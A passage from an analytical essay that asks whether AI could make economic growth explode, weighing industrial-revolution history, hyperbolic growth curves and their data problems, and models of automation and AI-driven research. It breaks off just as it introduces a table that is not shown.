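The main objection is that this culture was European, while the industrial revolution began in Britain. Mokyr answers that Britain had more clockmakers, millwrights and other craftsmen who could build what others had imagined. Another objection is that some famous inventors had little contact with science. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a weaver with hardly any schooling.

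In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was "the invention of the method of invention". The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) applies this idea to AI. If Whitehead was right, the main limit on growth was how quickly people found new ideas, and AI that did research could raise that limit again. This reading of British history gives the most support to the idea of an AI explosion. However, the British method consisted of habits, skills and institutions that people built up over two centuries, and no single machine provided it.

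### Land and wealth overseas

Britons also used land in other countries. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land. He thought Britain escaped this shortage because it could draw on the resources of the Americas and because its coal was close to its industries, while China's was far from its prosperous south. He used the term "ghost acres" for the land Britain would have needed to produce its American imports at home.

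He calculates that in about 1830, replacing the calories in Britain's sugar would have taken around 2 million acres of farmland, and replacing its North American timber about another million. Replacing the 263 million pounds of cotton Britain imported from America with the same weight of wool would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, at about 11 pounds of wool per acre. The total is about 26 million acres, compared with the 15 million that Wrigley's method gives for the land saved by British coal in 1800.

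Cotton makes up nearly nine tenths of this total, so the result depends on the choice of wool as the substitute. Pomeranz noted that half a million acres of flax could have supplied the same weight of fibre, which would cut the total to about 3.5 million acres. He set flax aside because it needed a lot of labour and manure, and because machines could not yet spin it as well as cotton. But Britain would not have given most of its land to sheep either. People would have worn more linen and bought less cloth, so the true saving was probably somewhere between the two totals. American cotton also arrived in bulk only after the 1790s, when spinning machines were already in use, so, like coal, it explains the industry's continued growth better than its beginning.

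Enslaved Africans and their descendants grew most of the cotton and sugar. Between 1701 and 1807, British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved people across the Atlantic. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery paid for British industry. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) tested this by comparing places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it compensated the slaveholders, and the records show who they were and how much they claimed.

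Rich places might have invested in slavery because they were already rich, so Heblich and colleagues also compared places whose slave wealth differed because of the weather at sea. Bad weather made voyages longer, so water ran out, disease spread and more of the enslaved people died. Traders whose ships met such weather lost money and more often left the business. Heblich and colleagues traced the traders to their families' home districts and found that districts whose traders had better weather had more slave wealth by 1833. Those districts also had more cotton mills, more manufacturing workers and higher property values. Before Britain entered the slave trade in the 1560s, they had not differed significantly from other places.

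The three economists then built a model of the economy and estimated that British income in 1833 would have been about 3.5 percent lower without slave wealth, a difference equal to roughly a decade of growth at the time. In the places most heavily involved in slavery, slave wealth raised local income by more than 40 percent, which helps to explain why industry grew up around Liverpool, the leading slave-trading port, and nearby Manchester.

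Sceptics have long pointed out that the profits of the slave trade itself came to only about 0.5 percent of GDP. Barbara Solow, an economic historian, put the profits from holding slaves at around 5 percent of GDP, equal to about 80 percent of all domestic investment, but not all of that money went into industry. The national figure of 3.5 percent depends on the model's assumptions about how much people invested and where, so it is less certain than the local pattern. It measures the effect of slaveholders' wealth, so it leaves out what mill owners gained from cheap cotton grown by slaves in the United States. Slave wealth significantly helped British industry, but on this estimate Britain would still have industrialised without it.

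### Parliament after 1688

Political explanations start with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which made Parliament stronger than the king. *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (2026), a Works in Progress article by Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood, argues that Parliament used its new power to reorganize property rights. Across Europe, land often had so many owners and claimants that nobody could expect to profit from improving it. Rulers in Spain and France tried to reform taxes and property in the eighteenth century, but nobles, clergy and local elites blocked them. In England, landowners controlled Parliament and trusted it to protect their interests, so they let it change the rules. By the 1830s, about a thousand trusts empowered by Parliament maintained some 20,000 miles of toll road.

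This resembles Marx's account of fetters, except that the old elite removed them for its own benefit. Dimitruk and Southwood write that nearly all of these changes were peaceful and had the consent of the people whose rights were redrawn. That is too generous, because Acts enclosing common land also took grazing rights from villagers who could not vote. The early start of productivity growth is another problem for this explanation, and Clark (1996) found no visible change in private returns on land after 1688. The new powers probably mattered more for building roads and canals later than for starting growth.

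### What the AI version leaves out

People who compare AI with the industrial revolution usually mention the steam engine and sometimes the method of invention, but rarely American land, slavery or the unusual prices that made machines profitable in Britain. They treat institutions mostly as obstacles, as in Amodei's remarks on drug approval, although Parliament also had to create new powers before anyone could build a canal.

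Better farming relieved Britain's shortage of food, overseas cotton its shortage of fibre, and coal its shortage of fuel, over different periods and for different reasons. Accounts that leave out some of these changes make it easy to credit a single invention. Allen argues that firms adopted machines because labour was expensive and energy was cheap. If he is right, the spread of AI will depend on the cost of chips and electricity relative to wages, as well as on what AI can do.

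### Could AI do for labour what coal did for land?

Whatever the mixture of causes, the economy became much less dependent on land, and AI might make it less dependent on labour. In 2026 ParrotRobot, the pseudonymous engineer who wrote *Explosive growth from substitution*, set out this parallel in detail. From 1600 to 1800, towns and small-scale industry grew, but land limited them until steam removed that limit. Computing grew similarly from about 1970 to 2022, while the economy as a whole still depended on workers. AI could now let firms replace those workers.

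For this to happen, AI systems would have to provide a large majority of the economy's output. Their whole supply chain would also have to need little labour, from writing applications and designing chips to building data centres and generating electricity. Both conditions matter, as a simple sum shows. Let s be the share of the economy that AI provides, a the share of AI's revenue that ends up as wages anywhere in its supply chain, and b the share that goes to wages in the rest of the economy. Then

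labour share of the whole economy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose AI provides 80 percent of output and the rest of the economy pays 60 percent of its income in wages. If AI's supply chain pays 10 percent of its income in wages, the overall labour share falls to 20 percent. If it pays 50 percent, the overall share is 52 percent, and the economy depends on people almost as much as before, even though AI systems do most of the final work.

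The revenue of AI companies is growing very quickly, but the labour share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. ParrotRobot knows of no serious estimate of how much labour AI's supply chain uses, but it may be a lot. A hospital scanner can cost more than a million dollars, largely because skilled people make small numbers of its parts and of the machines that produce them. Chip factories depend on similarly complex equipment. ParrotRobot thinks such equipment could become much cheaper if AI supplied the skilled labour, so the supply chain might eventually need far fewer people.

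That would probably happen in stages. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers and makes them more productive, then robots run factories alone, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The supply chain would still need many people in the first stage, so the second condition depends heavily on how soon capable robots arrive.

Coal could replace land because a mine took up few acres, but mining needed many workers. According to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, more than 7 percent of Britain's working-age men were coal miners in 1900. The economy became less dependent on land partly by using more labour. If AI replaced labour, firms would need more of something else, such as electricity, minerals or chips, and growth would depend on how quickly they could get it.

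Labour also has many more uses than land did. Coal replaced land chiefly as a source of heat and later of power, and even that took about three centuries. Workers nurse, teach, repair, negotiate and supervise, and the economy would depend on people until AI could do most of these jobs well. Customers may still prefer a person for some of them, whereas few households cared whether their heat came from coal or firewood. Workers can also learn new jobs, so those displaced by AI may move to work that still needs people.

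In one respect, replacing labour could have a much larger effect than coal did. People had to invent every machine that burned coal, but AI that replaced researchers could help to invent its own successors. Economists have modelled this possibility, but they cannot test their models against the British record.

The greatest difference is that most people live on their wages, whereas a few thousand families owned most of Britain's land, so relatively few households suffered if land became less important. If the labour share fell from 60 to 20 percent, as in the example above, output would have to triple to keep total wages the same. The owners of AI could sustain demand by spending their income or investing it in more machines. But firms that sell to ordinary households would lose much of their market unless those households also owned capital or received some other income.

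Unlike land, workers can also resist. British landowners did, using Parliament to keep out cheap foreign grain from 1815 to 1846 and protect their rents. Workers had far less power. When about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting with deadly force (Knowable Magazine). In today's democracies, most of the electorate depends on wages and could vote to tax AI, slow it down or share out its profits. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share of the gains. Strikes put pressure on employers only while employers need workers, so if AI replaced most labour, people would have to rely much more on their votes.

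## Does one acceleration make a larger one likely?

Some people who expect an economic explosion argue from the pattern of growth itself, which has sped up before and could speed up again. They say little about the details of the Industrial Revolution, such as coal, cotton or Parliament. According to the figures Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400, and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would bring growth to 30 percent a year.

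The forecast depends on how growth sped up in the past. If it has been accelerating continuously, following one formula, an explosion should be close. If it jumped two or three times for separate reasons, those jumps don't show when another will come, or whether one will.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially if its growth rate stays the same whatever its size, and hyperbolically if the growth rate rises with its size. If Y is output, the simplest hyperbolic formula is

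dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. When b = 1, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. When b = 0.5, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 41 percent. If b were 0, the growth rate would always be a, which is ordinary exponential growth.

To find the path of output, one collects the Y terms on one side and integrates. The result is Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − abt, where Y0 is output today, and rearranging it gives

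Y(t) = Y0(1 − t/T)^(−1/b), with T = 1/(abY0^b)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and output goes to infinity. Since aY0^b is today's growth rate, T is simply 1 divided by b times today's growth rate. With growth of 2 percent and b = 1, T is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. With b = 0.5 it is 100 years, and with b = 0.1 it is 500, so a small change in b moves the date a long way. The path for b = 1 looks like this:

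| Years from now | Output (today = 1) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% |
| 46.9 | 16 | 32% |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Nobody thinks output can be infinite, so T is best read as a date by which the formula must have stopped working. Growth stays fairly ordinary for most of the period. Halfway to the explosion, the economy would be growing at 4 percent, and people living in it might see nothing strange.

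### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a possible explanation for this pattern. Unlike a plough, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas. In a Malthusian economy, better methods produce more food, more food keeps more children alive, and the larger population has still more ideas.

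Suppose technology improves at a rate γL, where L is the number of people and γ is how inventive each person is. Land is fixed, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 1/λ percent more people at the same standard of living, where λ measures how much output depends on land. Population then grows at the rate (γ/λ)L, which is proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Since income per person stays at subsistence, total output grows at the same rate. Bouscasse and colleagues found a λ of 0.54 for England before 1760, so 1 percent better technology would have supported about 1.9 percent more people.

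Kremer compared estimates of the world's population with its growth rate from prehistory onwards, and found that growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each additional billion people. He also treated the end of the last ice age as a natural experiment, because rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population. By 1500 Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas had fewer than half a person, and Australia had about one person for every forty square kilometres. This fits the theory, but there are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

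The relationship stopped holding when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which more output no longer led to more people. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and is now below 1 percent. Under Kremer's relationship, today's population of more than 8 billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year.

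Davidson's theory explains both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since then. Without more people, machines and ideas do not produce enough extra output to make growth speed up, so growth in the leading economies settled at around 2 percent per person. This counts in the theory's favour, but it also means the old acceleration is no guide to the next century unless something replaces the missing births. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu all think AI workers could replace them. Without AI workers, the theory implies that growth will slow as population growth slows, and Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible.

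### Roodman's curve

In 2020 David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic formula to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible futures. In the central projection, output becomes infinite in 2047.

Readers can check roughly how well such a curve fits. On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate multiplied by the number of years left before T always equals 1/b. If T is 2047, Davidson's dates for 0.03 and 0.3 percent growth both give a product close to 2, so b is about 0.5. The growth rate the curve implies for any date is then 2 divided by the number of years left.

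| Date | Years left until 2047 | Growth on the curve | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 7,046 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1400 | 647 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| about 1905 | 142 | 1.4% | 3% |
| 2026 | 21 | 9.5% | about 3% |

In the early twentieth century, the world economy grew at about twice the rate the curve implies, and it now grows at about a third of the implied rate. Roodman found a similar pattern when he fitted the model only to data from before a given date and compared its prediction with the next figure. Growth was surprisingly fast during industrialisation and has been surprisingly slow in recent decades. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s. The economy is now more than six times as large, so with b = 0.5 the model implies growth above 12 percent a year.

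AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a plot of world output against doubling time on which the industrial revolution is almost perfectly on trend. It describes the analysis as very crude and offers no considered view. Both axes are logarithmic and cover an enormous range, so a growth rate that is wrong by a factor of two or three hardly shows, even though an error of that size is the difference between an ordinary economy and one close to exploding.

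In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an earlier hyperbola in *Science*, fitted to one to two thousand years of population estimates. It predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The real population kept pace with the formula for more than thirty years, into the 1990s. But for 2020 the formula predicted about 27 billion people, and there were 7.8 billion. A hyperbola can therefore predict well for decades and then fail because the conditions behind it have changed.

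### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a sequence of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | How many times faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought such a mode could well begin within a century, because world output had grown a few hundredfold during each earlier mode before the next replaced it. World output has already grown more than a hundredfold since 1820. He also considered a much slower mode, with output doubling every two years. Even if that mode lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after forty years.

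These numbers are much less solid than they look, because they depend heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. That doubling time means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Hanson's model treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry that has not yet reached its full speed. If we instead use the 23 years that world output actually takes to double at 3 percent growth, industry is only 40 times faster than farming, and the next mode would double output every one to seven months. That would still be an explosion, but the estimated doubling times are roughly four to thirteen times as long as before.

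A doubling every two weeks would multiply output 67 million times in a year. Most people would take this as a sign that the method is wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that we can predict the next ratio from two in the distant past.

### How much of the early data is guesswork

Curves and modes both depend on figures for periods when nobody measured output. As far as the researcher Ben Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Kremer's estimates for the years from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The figures for later centuries are not much better. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, a widely used series that starts in the year 1, takes all its figures before 1820 from a single database by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

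A long comment on Garfinkel's article mostly disagrees with him but accepts that much of this data is made up, often by people with their own theory of how populations grow. If a historian fills a gap by assuming that growth sped up, a curve that speeds up will fit the data.

The same comment points out that correcting one moderate error could remove the ancient acceleration. Kremer's figures put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Average growth then rises from 0.037 percent a year in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If the population in the year 1 was really 50 percent higher, at 255 million, average growth instead falls from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Nobody knows the world's population in the Roman era well enough to rule this out.

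Garfinkel agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well. The more reliable data, some of it from archaeology, slightly contradict steady acceleration. He also doubts Kremer's explanation. Re-estimating an important number in Kremer's model with newer data can make the hyperbolic pattern disappear, and the history of farming suggests that new ideas caused less of the early growth than Kremer assumed.

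The commenter answers that steady acceleration is the simpler hypothesis. A model with three separate growth rates and two dates for the jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is false. Yet it fits badly after 1500, the only period with reasonable data. The growth rate kept rising through those centuries instead of jumping once. The apparent jump may be a small, fast-growing part of the world becoming large enough to affect the total, much as cotton did within Britain.

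This is a fair defence of a gradual change, but it is weaker support for the claim that the pattern is thousands of years old. The rise in growth from 1500 to 1950 could be the latest part of a very long curve or a single slow transition that has now finished. The two readings differ mainly on what happened before 1500, where the data are worst, and after 1950. Growth stopped rising after 1950, which favours the finished transition, unless falling birth rates interrupted a curve that would otherwise have continued.

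### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the accelerating pattern in arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he considered what would follow if Garfinkel were right. His best guess was still that the data fit steady acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. But if the data fit separate growth modes instead, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, in which growth also rises dramatically this century.

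He adds that theory independently supports the possibility of an explosion, since most standard growth models imply one if machines take over both research and the production of goods. Better data about the Bronze Age would weaken the argument somewhat by removing one piece of supporting evidence, but it would not change those models.

The second point is stronger than the first. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern, and calls Hanson's projection a best guess for the case in which they do. So if growth has not accelerated steadily, history offers no real support for a forecast. It is still a reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, and Karnofsky needs only that to answer someone who demands extraordinary proof before considering an explosion at all. The likelihood of an explosion then depends on what AI can do and on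 whether the growth models are right.

### Ratios and differences

Even without ancient statistics, we can show that growth sped up at least once. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, borrows an argument from another economist, Lant Pritchett. People starve below a certain income, and American income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. If it had always grown 2 percent a year, it would have been at the minimum about 233 years ago, in the 1790s. But people were alive before the 1790s, and many Americans in that decade lived well above the minimum, so growth must have been much slower for most of history.

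Jones agrees that growth accelerated, but objects to describing the change as a ratio. Growth today is about 3 percent. If it was once 0.3 percent, it has risen tenfold; if 0.03 percent, a hundredfold; and if zero, as it probably was for long periods, the ratio is infinite. Extrapolating from these ratios, one could predict growth of 300 percent or more. The difference, however, is about 3 percentage points in every case. Jones concludes that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, but that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

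British figures have the same weakness. Growth in output per person rose roughly fifteenfold in the figures Clancy sets out, but less than fourfold in Broadberry's averages for longer periods. In Clark's figures, productivity growth starts close to zero, so almost any ratio is possible.

Davidson accepts that ratios of growth rates are sensitive to the starting rate, so he gives them less weight, but he still finds the argument somewhat persuasive. He imagines two economists in 1600. The first says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so another tenfold rise is possible. The second replies that history only shows a rise of about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The first economist would have been right. To stop people choosing an ancient rate close to zero, Davidson suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several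 doublings of world output.

The story works because Davidson knows what happened after 1600. Two economists in the 1900s could have had the same conversation. Growth had taken about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and about 500 years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the next tenfold rise had been quicker by the same factor, it would have taken about forty years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. This time the economist who used differences would have been much closer. Davidson's example does show that a forecast can sound absurd and still be correct, and he claims little more than that.

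Jones also tries to picture 30 percent annual growth. If income per person grew that fast for 25 years, people would be roughly a thousand times richer. All the progress in human history has raised American income to about a hundred times the starvation minimum, so those 25 years would have to multiply income by ten times as much as all of history has. Sustained explosive growth is therefore hard to imagine, but someone in 1600 would have found aeroplanes similarly hard to imagine.

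### Clancy's comparison with normal years

In July 2026, Clancy disputed a common comparison between people who doubt that growth could exceed 20 percent a year and someone in the 1700s, who would have been just as doubtful about modern growth, and wrong. Clancy's reason is that years in which output per person grew ten times as fast as its long-run average were relatively common when the industrial revolution began and are much rarer today.

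This is because the old average was tiny and the yearly swings were large, since a good or bad harvest affected the whole economy. Suppose, using round numbers as an illustration, that growth in output per person averaged 0.07 percent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year lies from the average) of 5 percentage points. If the swings followed a bell curve, growth would have passed 0.7 percent in about 45 years in 100. In a modern economy that averages 2 percent growth with a standard deviation of 4 points, growth would reach 20 percent about once in 300,000 years.

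Clancy then measures the acceleration against the yearly swings in growth. British growth rose by 0.95 percentage points, from 0.07 to 1.02 percent a year, which in the illustration is 0.19 of the old standard deviation. The same fraction of the modern standard deviation is 0.76 points, which would raise growth from 2 to about 2.8 percent. Clancy's own estimate from historical data is also around 2.8 percent for the leading economies, which is noticeably faster than today but less than a tenth of the explosive rate.

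But Clancy's measure understates how unusual sustained growth was, because it compares that growth with yearly swings in output. A bad harvest lowers output in one year and a normal harvest restores it in the next, so the swings largely cancel out over several decades. People in 1700 had often seen output per person rise by 1 percent in a year, but sustained growth at that rate was new, and over two centuries it makes people more than seven times as rich.

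In the illustration, if every swing reverses, average growth over fifty years has a standard deviation of only 5/50, or 0.1 points, so a rise of 0.95 points is more than nine standard deviations. In a modern economy, however, a recession often lowers output permanently. If every swing were permanent and independent of the others, the fifty-year average would have a standard deviation of 4/√50, or about 0.57 points. An equally unusual acceleration today would then add about 5.4 points and bring growth to between 7 and 8 percent.

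That result is probably too high, because some of the old swings did last, such as the decades of growth after the Black Death and the Civil War. Patchy records can cause the opposite error by exaggerating the early swings, which makes the industrial revolution look smaller on Clancy's measure. A fair estimate may be between 3 and 7 percent.

So the 2.8 percent figure is not robust, but Clancy's main point holds under a better measure. An acceleration as unusual as the British one would still leave growth far below 30 percent. This doesn't rule out a larger change, since the comparison only measures how surprising a change would be to people who judge by experience. People before 1700 could not have predicted steam engines from the yearly record.

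### One or two cases, or 150 steady years

History contains one well-documented acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, and a much vaguer one, the beginning of farming. Two events are too few to give a reliable frequency, and the estimate changes enormously with how one counts. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years is a rate of less than 2 percent per century. But one could also measure the same two events against doublings of output, on the theory that a larger economy produces new ideas faster. If each of Hanson's growth modes lasted about eight doublings, the chance of a new mode is about one in eight per doubling. At 3 percent growth, output doubles slightly more than four times in a century, so the chance per century rises to about 44 percent.

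The agricultural and industrial revolutions may also have little in common. Farming let people settle and feed many more children, but probably did little for the average person's standard of living. Industrialisation eventually raised incomes many times over. People group the two because growth rose in both, and then use the group as evidence that growth tends to rise.

Recent history supports the opposite inference. American output per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, interrupted mainly by the Depression. Halperin points out that running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived in that time, and that growth continued at the same steady rate. These technologies are a larger and more relevant set of cases than farming and steam for judging whether an important new technology will speed up growth, and none of them did. Someone who expects AI to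 be different therefore has to explain what it can do that electricity and computers could not.

Economists seem to rely on the recent record. In the most thorough survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates, with no information about earlier periods or advanced AI. They also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record when forecasting the next few years, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the longer record when forecasting the distant future.

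Growth can also be steady without having a stable cause. In Davidson's account, growth stayed at 2 percent because new ideas became harder to find while the number of people looking for them grew exponentially, and the two changes roughly balanced. Populations in most rich countries are now growing slowly or shrinking, so the number of researchers cannot keep rising at the old pace for long. If he is right, even 2 percent growth will be hard to maintain without a new source of ideas.

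## How AI could make growth explode, and what could stop it

AI could supply both ideas and workers. In standard models of economic growth, the two together make output grow faster and faster. But in the same models, a few tasks that still need people could be enough to prevent an explosion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how complete the automation has to be.

### What changes when people can build workers

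Economists often describe an economy with a formula such as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, which stands here for the stock of useful ideas. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, its output rises by 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. The next 23 percent takes another doubling, which costs twice as much, so investment in machines alone cannot keep an economy growing.

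If the country doubles its workers as well, output doubles, since it could build a copy of every factory and staff it the same way. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The new factories can use existing ideas without anyone having to reinvent them, so any new ideas would raise output to more than double. This gives the economy as a whole increasing returns.

The size of this bonus depends on how hard ideas are to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu take an exponent of about 0.32 from this work, which means doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25 percent. Adding the exponents of all the inputs that people can increase by investing output shows whether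 growth will speed up.

| What people can build | Sum of exponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| machines and ideas | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | investment alone cannot sustain growth |
| machines, ideas and AI workers | 0.3 + 0.32 + 0.7 = 1.32 | growth speeds up |

The difference comes entirely from labour's 0.7. Davidson argued that growth could explode because AI workers could restore the old link between more output and more labour. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They estimate about even odds themselves and call any figure below 20 percent unreasonably low.

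The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such results depend on small differences in the sum, since growth explodes if it is slightly above 1 and fades if it is slightly below. It also argues that the 0.32 would probably fall towards zero if the number of researchers multiplied. This is a fair criticism of the exact figure. But even if the figure fell to zero, the sum would be 1, which allows growth at a steady, possibly high, rate. Growth would fade only if production also needed a scarce input that nobody can build, such as land.

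### Growth from building AI workers

By a rough calculation, increasing returns this mild would take about a century to raise world growth from 3 to 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore add two faster ways for growth to explode. Firms could build AI workers very quickly, or automate enough tasks within a few years to cause a one-time jump in output.

Their model of the AI workforce has no new ideas in it at all. People save a share s of output and spend it on machines and AI workers. With American figures for capital and labour, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

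$150,000 × s^(10/7)

One estimate of the actual cost starts from a best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, computing at that rate cost about $15,000 a year. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computing the brain does. A higher estimate of 10^16 calculations a second raises the cost to $150,000, and people would then have to save everything they produced. Falling prices would help. The cost of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, which makes it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. But Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies and assume that huge orders for chips would not push up the price. They also estimated that the world's computing hardware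 could run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force. They do not strongly endorse the calculation, and it is best read as showing that explosive growth does not require AI to invent anything.

### AI research that feeds on itself

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so the feedback there could be faster than in the economy as a whole. Economists usually model research with an idea production function:

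dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δR^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as technology advances.

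Now suppose that AI does the research, and that A measures how much research each computer chip can do. With C chips, research effort is C × A, and the growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of chips stays fixed. This requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. For the American economy as a whole, the ratio is only 0.32, as shown in the table above. For AI software, central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4.

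This version of the model treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one good one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies, absurdly, that enough first-year computing students would do better research than the man who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. In his model, research speeds up by itself only if both improve fast enough. Without gains in capability, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Efficiency has to improve too, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

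Tadepalli estimates each from recent data, as a ratio that has to exceed 1. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) is 1.07. For capability, he uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete about half the time, based on the hours it would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, and arrives at a ratio of 3.45.

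Both ratios are very uncertain. Tadepalli varied all the inputs across the range of published estimates, and in 49 percent of simulations both ratios exceeded 1. He warns that the 49 percent is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the evidence and the data come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more reliable result. It is also the input researchers have measured worst, with estimates that differ about tenfold.

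The capability figure may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for AI, in direct proportion. Some short tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run, may be among the last that AI learns to do well. The model also leaves out the chips that companies need to run experiments and train new systems, and a shortage of chips could stop the process too.

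Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a different assumption, that improvements feed back instantly. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the improvements arrive once a year instead, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It still grows faster than any exponential curve, but it is always finite.

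Ord proves that in a process made of separate steps, a quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into the time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, training a model or manufacturing a new chip takes some minimum time, so the steps can't keep getting shorter. Ord's result makes infinite growth at a finite date much less likely, even in theory, but growth of 30 percent a year doesn't require ever-shorter steps.

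### Weak links

Fast progress in AI research would raise world output only as far as the rest of the economy could use it. A hospital with free software still needs nurses, beds and medicines. Economists call such essential tasks weak links and measure their importance with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

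The gain from making some tasks free follows from the usual formula for combining tasks, in which output Y satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum of one term for each task

In a competitive market, a task's term makes up the same fraction of the sum as the task does of total income. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so producing an unlimited amount of a task shrinks its term to zero. If tasks with an income share of s become free, the sum falls to (1 − s) of its former size. Output is therefore multiplied by

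(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the multiple is 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of American output, so free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent. Doing the same for tasks worth half of output would double it. The table gives the multiple for other cases.

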